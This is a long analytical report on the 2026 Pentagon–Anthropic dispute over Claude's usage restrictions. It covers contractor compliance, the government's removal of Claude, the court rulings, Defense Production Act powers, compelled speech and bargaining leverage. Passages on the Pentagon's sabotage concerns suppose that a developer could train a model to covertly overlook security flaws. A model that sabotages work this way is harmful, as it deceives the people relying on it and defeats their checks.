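Lawyers are less sure about code that Claude has already helped to write. Trade associations told Lin that their members had "no clear guidance" on products containing work done with Anthropic's help. The firm can argue that finished code is not an Anthropic product, and that its engineers can read and test the code, which they cannot do with a model's weights. The Pentagon could reply that a biased model may have introduced flaws, which was Michael's worry about weapons designers using Claude. The firm's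 reading of a ban on products and services seems better, but it should still get the contracting officer's answer in writing before it certifies that its software contains nothing from Anthropic.

The firm may also be using Claude without realizing it, since another company's coding tool can send requests to Claude in the background. The National Law Review tells contractors to look for both direct and indirect uses. The FAR requires the firm to make a reasonable inquiry into information it already has, such as invoices and license terms, but does not require an audit.

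**The payroll office.** Hegseth's post would have forced the firm to cancel the payroll office's Claude subscription. With that ban gone, the firm probably has nothing to remove or report. The D.C. Circuit noted in April that the Pentagon had not stopped contractors from using Claude in work for other customers, but payroll is work for the firm itself, so the court's statement does not quite cover it. There is more doubt if Claude checks timesheets for hours the firm bills to the Navy, or if the firm charges part of the subscription to the contract. A Pentagon lawyer could then argue that the firm is using Claude in performance of the contract, though that phrase more naturally means doing the work the Navy ordered. The firm could avoid the argument by keeping Claude away from records of defense work.

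The payroll office's use of Claude could still cause trouble if a prime contractor asks the firm to certify that it uses no Anthropic products. The law does not seem to require so broad a certification, and the firm could not truthfully make it. A knowingly false one could expose the firm to damages and penalties under the False Claims Act, so the firm should ask to limit the wording to work on the contract. If the prime contractor refuses, the firm may have to choose between Claude and the contract. Prime contractors' caution could thus preserve part of the boycott that Lin struck down.

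### How the government removed Claude

Several civilian agencies acted within days of Trump's post. State Department staff received internal instructions "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP" and to remove the company as a subcontractor. Leaders at the Department of Homeland Security ordered firewall blocks on Anthropic's tools, and the Department of Health and Human Services moved to disable Claude. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear weapons stockpile, told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models and sent the company stop-work orders.

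In the California case, the government called these decisions "internal IT housekeeping". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that description because one agency after another had said it was carrying out the president's directive.

Some agencies then turned to a newer Anthropic model. On 7 April the company announced that it would deploy Mythos for defensive cybersecurity work. According to news reports cited in Lin's order, NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) began deploying it around mid-April, and the Office of Management and Budget was preparing rules to let more agencies use it. NASA is the clearest example of an agency returning to Anthropic, because it had ended at least some access to the company's services after Trump's post.

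The NSA's use is harder to reconcile with the government's position, because the NSA is part of the Pentagon and the Section 4713 designation was in force at the time. A defender of the Pentagon could say that finding security flaws is a narrower task than running a weapons system, but the government gave Lin no evidence to explain the arrangement. Her injunction allowed but did not require civilian agencies to restore Claude, and published accounts do not show how many did.

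The Pentagon took longer than planned to move off Anthropic's models. Hegseth's six-month period ended in late August, and the 180 days in the removal memorandum ended on 1 September. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of classified work had moved to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said that work on Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for organizing military intelligence, had moved "months ago", and he expected to finish the rest by the end of September.

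On 5 October a Pentagon official told the BBC that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". MeriTalk received the same statement (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). The BBC had asked about Claude because several people familiar with the matter said the Pentagon was still using it widely. They said the department had used Claude as recently as the previous week, including in operations against Iran, and that Claude was embedded in Maven (*Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, the BBC report as republished by MyJoyOnline).

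These accounts can be partly reconciled. Michael had said that a tenth of the classified work still had to move, and that tenth could have included the use in September that the BBC's sources described. However, his claim that Maven had switched months earlier is hard to reconcile with sources who stressed Claude's role in the platform. Michael wanted to show that the Pentagon could manage without Anthropic. The BBC's sources included contractors and former officials, who may not have known the latest state of every system.

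In mid-October Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, confirmed that Maven no longer used Claude, according to Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*. He said the Pentagon now relied on models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, and that the change had not disrupted operations. Sankar knows the platform well, but his company sells it and has an interest in saying that customers can easily change models. Lauren Kahn, a former US defense official, told the BBC that the delay showed such systems are "not just plug and play".

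No independent audit of the removal has appeared. Claude had probably left Maven by October at the latest. The evidence on smaller systems is weaker, because it is mainly the Pentagon's one-sentence statement.

### The losses Anthropic claimed

Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients if all the measures took full effect. It estimated that its 2026 revenue would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers had contacted it with worries about the orders. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract had replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, an agency outside the Pentagon.

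The government did not rebut the estimate, but the estimate is a forecast by the company that stood to gain from it. Anthropic also assumed that it would lose business with all federal agencies and defense contractors. That never fully happened, because Lin blocked both posts within a month. The surviving designation covers only Pentagon work, so the actual loss is probably smaller than Anthropic predicted, though it could still be large.

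The contractors' losses are even less clear. The trade associations reported canceled contracts and frozen partnerships, and said that some members had to redesign products to keep their Pentagon work. The passages Lin quoted contain no total for these costs.

It is also somewhat unclear which contracts Anthropic lost. The D.C. Circuit wrote in April that the Pentagon had canceled its contracts with the company. Over the summer, the government argued in California that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts, and Lin said this was because of her injunction. The government's argument is consistent with the D.C. Circuit's statement only if its lawyers meant contracts outside the Pentagon.

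In November, Anthropic was still claiming billions of dollars in lost business and damage to its reputation, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. No court has determined an amount. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its stock market debut that month, and its shares rose 17 percent on the first day, which suggests that the exclusion did not deter investors. But a company can grow quickly and still lose most of its defense business, and the share price does not show how much Anthropic would have earned without the exclusion.

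### Why the appeals court refused a stay

In the spring, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the Section 4713 designation until the court decided the case. In deciding whether to grant such a stay, a court considers whether the company is likely to win, whether it would suffer irreparable harm without the stay, whether the stay would harm the other side, and what the public interest requires. Courts treat the last two questions as one when the other side is the government.

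In its order of 8 April, the D.C. Circuit decided the request by comparing the harms and did not say who was likely to win.

The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, because it could not recover lost income from the government even if it won. They treated its constitutional complaints as mostly financial too. They reasoned that a hearing before the designation would have been valuable to the company only as a way to keep its contracts, and that Anthropic had not shown it had become more reluctant to speak. In August, Lin held instead that losing a constitutional right is itself an irreparable injury.

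The panel also doubted that the losses were as large as Anthropic suggested. It quoted Amodei's public statement that the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected, and his message to employees that the public saw them as heroes and that the company's app was second in the App Store. It still thought the losses could be significant, especially if other agencies followed the Pentagon. Mondaq says the panel credited evidence of billions in lost revenue, but the order gives no figure. Lin's injunction, which had taken effect six days earlier, reduced the danger that the exclusion would spread to other agencies.

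On the government's side, the judges gave most weight to the war with Iran. They thought a stay would force the military to keep dealing with "an unwanted vendor of critical AI services" during the conflict. They noted that Anthropic supplied regular updates to Claude, that the two sides had disagreed about its use in military operations, and that Amodei had accused the Pentagon of lying. They concluded that extending the use of Claude, even through contractors, would be a substantial imposition on military operations.

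The panel was right that wrongly granting a stay could do more damage than wrongly refusing one. But a stay need not have forced the Pentagon to use Claude, just as Lin's injunction had not. A stay would mainly have taken away the Pentagon's special power to keep Claude out of its contractors' work. The Pentagon could still have tried to negotiate that restriction contract by contract, though more slowly.

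The Pentagon's later conduct also weakens the argument. If the BBC's sources are right, the military kept using Claude against Iran for almost six months after the order. That is consistent with a careful phase-out, since a commander may need to keep a product until its replacement works, but it suggests the military could have tolerated a stay while the court considered the case.

The refusal left the exclusion in place throughout the litigation. The panel sped up the case to limit the damage, but still took more than five months to rule. It also left open the government's suggestion that the review statute does not allow the court to grant a stay at all. If a later panel accepts that, even a supplier with a strong case would have to bear its losses until the final decision and could not recover them afterward.

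## Powers to compel an AI developer

Hegseth chose to exclude Anthropic, which only removed it as a supplier. On 24 February he had also threatened an order under the Defense Production Act (DPA), which might have let the government keep using Anthropic's product over the company's objections.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the DPA in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the president could direct private industry for national defense. Title I contains the power to compel. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, explains that this power takes two forms. One is the priority order, which requires a company to fill the government's order before anyone else's. A priority order for Claude would require Anthropic to serve the Pentagon first, with the same product that other customers get. The government regularly issues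 such orders, including for software.

The rest of Title I is broader and mostly untested. The president may require a company to accept a contract it doesn't want. He may also allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he thinks national defense requires. Officials rationed aluminum and copper this way during the Korean War. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, who found that presidents have barely used the allocation power since then. Willfully disobeying a Title I order is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison.

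The president must also find that a material is "scarce and critical", and that the military can't get enough of it without seriously disrupting the civilian market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). In the statute itself, this condition applies when the government controls the general distribution of a material, so an order for the Pentagon's own copies of Claude might not trigger it. If it did apply, the government would struggle to prove scarcity, because Hegseth had told Anthropic he had many other vendors and Anthropic can copy a trained model at little cost. However, the computers that run the model are in short supply.

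Title VII lets the government demand information. President Biden used it in his 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers of the most powerful models to report on their training, how they protected their model weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Biden's use of Title VII makes it harder for a company to argue that the DPA does not cover AI at all, as Rozenshtein points out, but a duty to report on a model is far milder than an order to supply or change it.

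The DPA is in force, but most of its powers will lapse after 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews them. The last full defense bill extended them only to 30 September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Trump signed a stopgap funding law on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). The Senate's text moved the DPA's expiry to 11 December, as shown in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) lists defense production among the programs that the signed law extended.

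Congress may extend the DPA again in December. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) counts another round of temporary extensions among the most likely outcomes. But Congress has let the law lapse before, most recently in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. A House bill, H.R. 7688, would renew the DPA until September 2031 and allow Title I orders only to address a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The Congressional Research Service reports that a House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, and that the Senate had no matching bill by mid-August. The new condition might not protect an AI developer much, because presidents declare national emergencies readily and keep dozens in force for years.

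### The threat against Anthropic

Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported the threat on the day of the meeting. Democratic Senators Warren and Kim objected in *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA* that Congress had passed the law to mobilize industry in emergencies. The Associated Press' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* reported that some experts thought this use of the law would be unprecedented and open to legal challenge.

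Lawfare reported that the administration had apparently dropped the idea by 27 February. Trump threatened that day to force Anthropic to help with the phase-out, but did not say which law he had in mind.

The administration has since used the DPA for less coercive purposes. It invoked the law to let munitions makers solve supply problems together, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. In October it turned to the law's funding to increase fuel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026).

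### What an order could require

The government's case is strongest if it wants only a model that Anthropic already sells, on Anthropic's usual terms, because a priority order covers that directly. But such an order would have achieved little in February, because Anthropic was willing to sell on those terms. It would matter more if a developer left military work altogether, or ran short of computing power and served its commercial customers first.

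Hegseth more likely wanted Anthropic to drop the two restrictions from the contract. The government would say that this changes only the terms of sale, not the product, because the model's weights and abilities stay the same. Anthropic would say that the government is demanding a new product, because it doesn't offer Claude to anyone without those restrictions. The regulation on priority orders gives Anthropic some support, since a company may normally reject an order from a buyer who won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale", but the Commerce Department can direct otherwise. The allocation power also lets the president set conditions. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of that power arguably favors the government, though he agrees with Charlie Bullock, who has also analyzed how the DPA applies to AI, that neither side has "a slam dunk".

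Anthropic's own evidence in the California case would help the government here. The company showed that its usage policy was purely contractual, which also made the restrictions look like terms of sale rather than part of the product.

Even if the Pentagon won this argument, it might not get what it wanted. If Anthropic has trained Claude to refuse a task, Claude will keep refusing it regardless of the contract, and the government would have to order Anthropic to retrain the model.

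That demand is the hardest to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Some agencies have claimed that the DPA lets them force a company to accept contracts for products it doesn't ordinarily make. Baker thinks Congress would have had to grant that power clearly, and it didn't. By default, the regulation lets a company reject an order for "an item not supplied". Courts also apply the major questions doctrine, under which an agency that claims a vast new power needs clear authorization from Congress.

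The government can cite the DPA's definition of services, which includes developing a critical technology item. It could add that Anthropic already makes a separate version of Claude for national security customers, so making another would be the kind of work the company already does. Anthropic could answer that it has never made a version for the two uses it forbids.

The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a general law that lets courts issue orders in support of their work. In one of those cases, a magistrate judge in New York refused because the government was asking for authority that Congress had chosen not to grant. The Defense Production Act expressly authorizes compulsion, so the government would start from a stronger position than the FBI did. A court might still hesitate to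 make a company build something at odds with its own product.

A developer that received any of these orders would probably comply under protest, to avoid the criminal penalties, and ask a court to block the order within days. But as Baker notes, officials can sometimes get what they want just by having the power.

### Whether forced retraining is compelled speech

The First Amendment generally stops the government from making people express views they reject. Anthropic could argue that training consists of editorial choices about what Claude will say, and that an order to remove Claude's refusals would make the company express values it opposes. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not require a designer to create wedding websites for same-sex couples, because the websites would be her own expression. Claude's answers are less directly Anthropic's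 own expression, since the company does not write them or see most of them.

The government would cite *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), in which the Court upheld a law that withheld federal money from universities whose law schools kept military recruiters out. The justices reasoned that a school does not endorse what recruiters say by hosting them. Similarly, an officer using Claude on a classified network would not mistake its list of targets for Anthropic's opinion about the war.

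Rozenshtein calls the question unsettled. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, but several justices questioned how far that protection extends.

The answer may depend on what the government orders the company to change. An order to make a model better at ranking phone records or picking out vehicles looks more like regulation of conduct than of speech, because the model is performing a function. Anthropic's claim would be much stronger if officials ordered it to rewrite the document of principles it uses to train Claude, because people wrote that document to express the company's values. Anthropic would probably still rely first on its argument about the DPA's text, since courts prefer not to decide constitutional questions when they can decide a case on the statute.

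### Essential and dangerous at once

The February ultimatum looks contradictory, since the government compels a company to supply the military because its product is essential to national security, and excludes a company because its product threatens national security. Rozenshtein found the two positions difficult to reconcile, and TechNet and other trade associations complained of "internal contradictions" in the administration's actions. Lin treated the combination as evidence of the officials' motive.

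The government can fairly reply that depending on an unreliable supplier is itself the danger. Suppose a town gets all its water from one private plant, and the owner says he may refuse to supply some neighborhoods. The town could reasonably force him to keep pumping this year while it builds its own plant. Lawfare thinks the designation has serious legal problems but accepts that, from the government's perspective, Claude raised some concerns about vendor reliability. The D.C. Circuit also treated the technology and its supplier separately in April, when it referred to "vital AI technology" (quoted by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse) while letting the Pentagon reject one company that makes it.

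This answer works only if the Pentagon depended on Claude. It did in the short run, since it needed about seven months to remove the model from its systems. But Hegseth's remark about other vendors suggests that he expected to manage without Claude eventually. Short-term dependence would at most justify making Anthropic serve during a transition, which the company had offered to do voluntarily.

Whether compulsion makes sense also depends on how the supplier is unreliable. An order might remove the refusals if the government's concern is that Anthropic will refuse certain tasks. But compulsion makes things worse if the concern is sabotage, because the Pentagon would be ordering a hostile developer to train models for its most sensitive work and could not fully check the results. The Michael memo warned of sabotage, and a government that seriously expected it would not want Anthropic's engineers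 to retrain Claude under duress.

Under the D.C. Circuit's interpretation of Section 4713, a supplier can be both essential and a supply chain risk, because open refusals are enough to make it a risk. It is much harder for a supplier to be both under Lin's interpretation of Section 3252, which requires a reason to suspect covert interference.

### Other ways to control AI developers

The table ranks the main powers that officials used or proposed by how much control each would give the state.

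| Rank | Power | Control over the developer | Legal authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full public ownership | Decides what the company trains, releases and sells | Probably a new law, plus compensation for the owners |
| 2 | DPA orders | Obtains existing models, perhaps on the government's terms; retraining is doubtful | Existing law until 11 December; mostly untested beyond priority orders |
| 3 | Mandatory testing before release | Can delay or block a model | New law |
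| 4 | Export controls | Can block sales and transfers abroad | Existing law |
| 5 | Agency investigations | Obtains documents and testimony; can lead to binding orders | Existing law, but penalties usually require a violation |
| 6 | Voluntary testing and the White House accord | Only what the companies agree to | None |

The powers that give the government the most control generally require a new law. The Defense Production Act (DPA) is the exception. The president already has that power, which is why Hegseth's threat was credible.

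The original DPA also allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. Some older mobilization laws still let a president take over a plant that refuses a defense order, but Congress wrote them for factories, and it is unclear whether they could cover an AI company.

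Buying shares is easier, but a small stake gives the government little control. When it agreed to take about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, it also agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. H.R. 7688 would limit share purchases under the Defense Production Act (DPA).

Testing before release has so far been voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to give a testing center in the Commerce Department early access to their models. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would make testing compulsory through a program at the Department of Energy. The control this gave the state would depend on whether officials could stop a release or only read the results.

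Under export control law, the Commerce Department can require a license to send chips or model weights abroad. In January 2025 it issued a rule covering the weights of the most advanced closed models, but in May it announced that it would not enforce the rule. A developer can lose foreign customers because of such rules, but they don't govern how it trains a model or whom it serves at home.

Agencies can also investigate developers. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, can demand a developer's internal documents without accusing it of anything. A company that settles a case may agree to years of supervision. The White House accord of 29 September, in which leading AI companies accepted internal controls and outside auditors, is weaker because it is voluntary and the government cannot enforce it in court.

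### How China directs its AI companies

China's government can already do much of what would be legally doubtful under the DPA, and it routinely tells companies how their models must behave. Since August 2023, its rules have required chatbots offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". Developers of many of these chatbots must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the internet regulator before release.

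Chinese law also requires companies to support intelligence work and lets the state requisition civilian resources for defense. State-backed investors hold small stakes in parts of ByteDance and other technology companies. These "golden shares" come with special rights, such as a board seat. The Communist Party has committees inside most large private firms.

Chinese officials often don't need a formal order. In September 2025, China's internet regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's AI chips. Chinese companies can lobby or delay, but none could realistically refuse the military in public, sue the defense ministry and win an injunction. American officials also use informal pressure, as Hegseth did when he raised the DPA, but Anthropic was able to refuse his terms and challenge his response in court.

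## How much the government and the AI firms need each other

Anthropic could refuse Hegseth's terms partly because it could do without the Pentagon's business. In bargaining theory, a party's outside option is what it gets if the talks fail. A house seller with a second buyer waiting, for example, can hold out for a better price. A negotiator can strengthen its position by improving its own outside option or worsening the other side's. The Pentagon did both, by signing up OpenAI and by threatening Anthropic's business with everyone else.

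### What Anthropic risked by refusing

The agreement of July 2025 was worth up to $200 million over two years, or at most $100 million a year. That was at most about 0.7 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year), which the company reported as roughly $14 billion in February 2026, according to Particle News. This share leaves out what contractors such as Palantir paid for Claude. Direct sales to other agencies added little, since Anthropic's prospectus, the document it published before selling shares, puts all contracts with government agencies at less than 1 percent of annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*.

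If the Pentagon had threatened only to stop buying from Anthropic, refusal would have made sense as long as keeping the two restrictions was worth more to the company than $100 million a year. Hegseth threatened much more in his post of 27 February, which told every company that sells to the military to stop dealing with Anthropic.

There is no public figure for the share of Anthropic's revenue that came from military contractors, but it was probably large. In the first half of 2026, about 11,900 customers that each spent at least $100,000 a year provided 74 percent of its revenue. They included every Fortune 10 company and more than half of the Fortune 500, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Eyes $40 Trillion Market as Revenue Surges Ahead of IPO*. Many companies of that size sell something to the Pentagon.

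Suppose 30 percent of the $14 billion came from military contractors, and half of that business left. Anthropic would lose $2.1 billion a year, 21 times the value of the agreement. If it put the chance of the ban lasting at one in four, its expected loss would be $525 million a year. Refusing would also lose it the agreement, bringing the expected cost to $625 million a year. These percentages are invented, but they show how the threat could multiply the cost of refusing without changing how useful Claude was to the Pentagon. In court, Anthropic estimated its loss at several billion dollars.

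Anthropic refused anyway. It may have valued the restrictions very highly, or it may have expected a court to block the ban. That would have been reasonable, since the government later conceded that no statute authorized the ban. But even an unlawful threat can hurt a company, because customers may leave before a judge rules.

Both sides also had to consider later negotiations. If the Pentagon had made an exception for Anthropic, other developers could have asked for the same one. If Anthropic had dropped limits it called essential, later customers would have known that enough pressure works. This helps explain why the two sides fell out over restrictions that seem to have blocked little of the Pentagon's work.

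### Anthropic's revenue in 2026

Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. Its annual rate rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion by late May, according to Patience (2026), *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* covers the first two quarters and the press reports on the third. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* has the third-quarter figure that the company later filed. In the table, annual rates for single quarters are the quarterly figures multiplied by four.

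| Period | Reported figure | Annual rate | Who gave it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | Annual rate | $9 billion | Analyst firm | Patience |
| February 2026 | Annual rate | $14 billion | Company | Particle News |
| January–March | $4.7 billion | About $19 billion | Company, in its prospectus | Understanding AI |
| Late May | Annual rate | $47 billion | Company | Particle News |
| April–June | $11.56 billion | About $46 billion | Company, in its amended filing | Financial Express |
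| July–September, first reports | $16.8 billion | About $67 billion | Press, before the company published a figure | Understanding AI |
| July–September | $16.96 billion | About $68 billion | Company, in its amended filing | Financial Express |

These figures don't show whether the dispute helped or hurt Anthropic. Patience attributes the growth mainly to business customers and to Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Lin had also blocked the boycott by the end of March, so most of the growth came while contractors were free to buy from Anthropic. Growth slowed in the third quarter, when revenue rose about 47 percent after more than doubling in the second. Understanding AI calls the reason for the slowdown the biggest open question about the company's finances.

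Anthropic's growth changed its bargaining position. At the third-quarter pace, the Pentagon's $100 million a year is about 0.15 percent of revenue, so it matters even less than it did in February. But a boycott would now cost about $10 billion, under the same assumptions that earlier gave a loss of $2.1 billion.

Anthropic could probably survive a long court fight, since it had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. But by the end of September it had committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing, according to Financial Express. It needs hundreds of billions of dollars in annual revenue to recover that money. With such large fixed commitments, it could easily lose one small customer but would struggle if it lost a large part of its market.

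Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the fight could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends. It adds that customers might delay purchases, decide against them or demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). A company selling shares has legal reasons to list every plausible risk, so the warning is weak evidence that customers were doing any of this.

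### What the Pentagon risked by cutting Anthropic off

Hegseth was right that the Pentagon had other vendors, but it couldn't switch to them quickly. In mid-June the department announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. It said it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider", according to Fortune (2026), which amounts to admitting that it had relied heavily on one company. Moving those workflows took about three and a half months, and the department did not declare the full move finished until October.

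The Pentagon's alternatives were therefore weak in February but improved every month. It has not published the cost of switching models. Engineers had to connect new models to existing software and test them again, and contractors paid for some of that work.

The military was still using Claude in the war with Iran, which made an abrupt break more dangerous. Anthropic offered to help with the transition, though it could have tried to exploit the military's dependence by threatening to withdraw its engineers or refuse replacement models. Such a threat in wartime would have been strong evidence for the Pentagon's claim that Anthropic was a supply chain risk. It would also have achieved little at first, since the installed copies of Claude would have kept working.

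The Pentagon's break with Anthropic may still not be complete. According to Freedom Bunker, CNBC asked Michael on 20 November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. He said the Pentagon was not using it for "war activities", "supply chain activities" or the things Anthropic refuses to do. His answer does not rule out other uses, and is narrower than the department's statement in October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

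### How Mythos changed the position

In April Anthropic had a new model, Mythos, that the government wanted. It was unusually good at finding security flaws in software, which could help agencies repair their systems or help an attacker break into them. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before letting anyone outside the company use the model. It later gave government partners access and committed resources to securing critical software at no cost to national security customers, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

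On 17 April, nine days after the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos. Anthropic's evidence describes the talks as "productive and constructive". Around the same time, NASA and the Pentagon's own NSA were reportedly starting to use the model.

In May Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling, according to Freedom Bunker. Separating the two makes some sense, because an engineer can check whether a software flaw reported by Mythos exists, so the agency doesn't have to trust the model's judgment as it might in combat. The distinction is weaker if the Pentagon seriously feared sabotage, because a hostile developer could train its model to overlook certain flaws.

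Mythos gave the government more to lose by cutting Anthropic off completely, but the government did not lift the designation in response. Agencies could get the model without the Pentagon conceding anything. Anthropic also had a reason to share it that was unrelated to bargaining, since a flaw in widely used software endangers everyone who runs it. There is no public sign that Anthropic made access conditional on a settlement.

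The model's abilities also gave the government a reason to intervene. In June the Commerce Department imposed worldwide export restrictions on two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers to make sure it complied, according to Mint, and sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against the restrictions. The department later lifted them, and Anthropic switched the models back on.

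The export order gave the government far more power over Anthropic than the Pentagon's contract did. Anthropic loses less than 1 percent of its revenue if an agency stops buying Claude, but the government can use an export order to interrupt sales of the company's leading products to everyone, without finding that the company is a supply chain risk. Anthropic therefore has reason to stay on good terms with the government even if it never wants another military contract.

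### Rivals, suppliers and investors

Each AI company that signs with the Pentagon makes it easier for the department to do without the others. OpenAI signed within hours of the break, and by May eight technology companies had agreements covering classified networks. The developers might have obtained stronger limits if they had all held out for them. But each had a reason to sign while the others hesitated, because the first to sign would get the work. If the companies had explicitly agreed to refuse a customer, they could also have broken competition law.

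Anthropic's rivals gained from its loss, but a company that takes over the work also risks a similar dispute, because the D.C. Circuit's definition of manipulation could apply to it too.

Hegseth's ban could have done the most damage through Anthropic's suppliers. Anthropic buys computing from Amazon, Google and SpaceXAI, among others, and all three belong to corporate groups that do business with the military. If the ban on "any commercial activity" had been applied literally, they would have had to stop selling computing to Anthropic. The company could then have lost the ability to serve even the customers who wanted to stay, which would have been much more serious than losing $2.1 billion in sales.

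Fully enforcing the ban would also have hurt the suppliers. They expect to receive much of the money that Anthropic has committed to computing, and Amazon and Google own shares in the company. The Pentagon would have had to make some of its most important technology contractors give up a very large customer, which made full enforcement unlikely regardless of the law.

Most investors were not deterred. In late May, while the Section 4713 designation was in force, they put $65 billion into Anthropic at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). Lin had blocked the boycott by then, so they were investing in a company that had lost the Pentagon as a customer but kept its other customers. At least one investor, a venture capital firm associated with Donald Trump Jr. called 1789 Capital, reportedly abandoned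 an investment worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, officials can also affect the company by what they say about it. The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day and were trading at around $87.63 the next morning, when Michael repeated on CNBC that Anthropic was a supply chain risk. They were already falling, so his remarks may not have caused the drop. Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist, criticized the timing, saying "Maybe not the day to be on CNBC", according to Freedom Bunker. His reaction suggests that attacking a widely held stock may also hurt the administration politically.

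### Trade associations and employees

Four technology trade associations, whose members include AI developers and government contractors, argued that the Pentagon was weakening its own future position. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed on their behalf, warned that technology companies "will rationally recalculate" whether selling to the government is worth the risk. If some stop bidding, the Pentagon will have fewer alternatives in the next dispute and may pay more. The brief also argued that treating an American company like a foreign adversary would help China export its own AI.

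The largest developers have not behaved this way so far, since the eight agreements came after the designation. But companies can respond without leaving. They can charge more, keep their newest products off military networks or insist on stronger contract terms, and the public might not find out. A small software company with little government business might decline to bid.

Employees of AI companies can also affect the bargaining, because few people know how to build frontier models and those who do can usually find other jobs. The 38 employees who supported Anthropic in Lin's court included some from OpenAI and Google, although staff rarely side publicly with their employer's competitor. But they signed in a personal capacity and were a tiny fraction of the workforce, and both companies took the Pentagon's work anyway. Google's employees had been much more effective eight years earlier.

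### Apple in 2016 and Google in 2018

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in drone video, and Google supplied some of the technology. Several thousand Google employees signed a letter against the work in 2018, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it ended the following year. The contract was reportedly worth at least $9 million, less than 0.01% of the annual revenue of Google's parent company, though internal emails suggested the work could grow much larger.

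Google risked far more by upsetting its engineers than by losing the contract. The Pentagon had months to find other suppliers for a young project, and it did not try to punish Google for refusing. Maven later grew into the Palantir platform that used Claude. In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, and its models are now among those that have replaced Claude in Maven.

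In February 2016 a magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino. Apple refused, saying that the software would endanger the security of every iPhone. The government had to rely on the courts because there was no contract it could threaten to cancel and no competitor it could ask instead, since iPhones accept only system software that Apple has approved. Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, called for a boycott of Apple but had no power to order one.

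The FBI had a better alternative than it had told the court. Six weeks after the order, it dropped the case because an outside company had found a way into the phone, reportedly for about $1 million. The Justice Department's inspector general later found that the FBI had not asked all of its vendors for help until just before it went to court, when one of them was already close to a solution.

| | Apple, 2016 | Google, 2018 | Anthropic, 2026 |
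|---|---|---|---|
| What the government wanted | New software to unlock a phone | Continued work on drone video | Claude without the two restrictions |
| Revenue directly at stake | None | At least $9 million, reportedly | Up to $100 million a year |
| Government's alternative | An outside company's method | Other contractors, with months to prepare | Rival models, after about seven months of switching |
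| Pressure the government used | Court order | None beyond the contract | Designation, attempted boycott and threat of compulsion |
| Immediate result | FBI withdrew | Google left when the contract ended | Pentagon replaced Claude; Anthropic sued |

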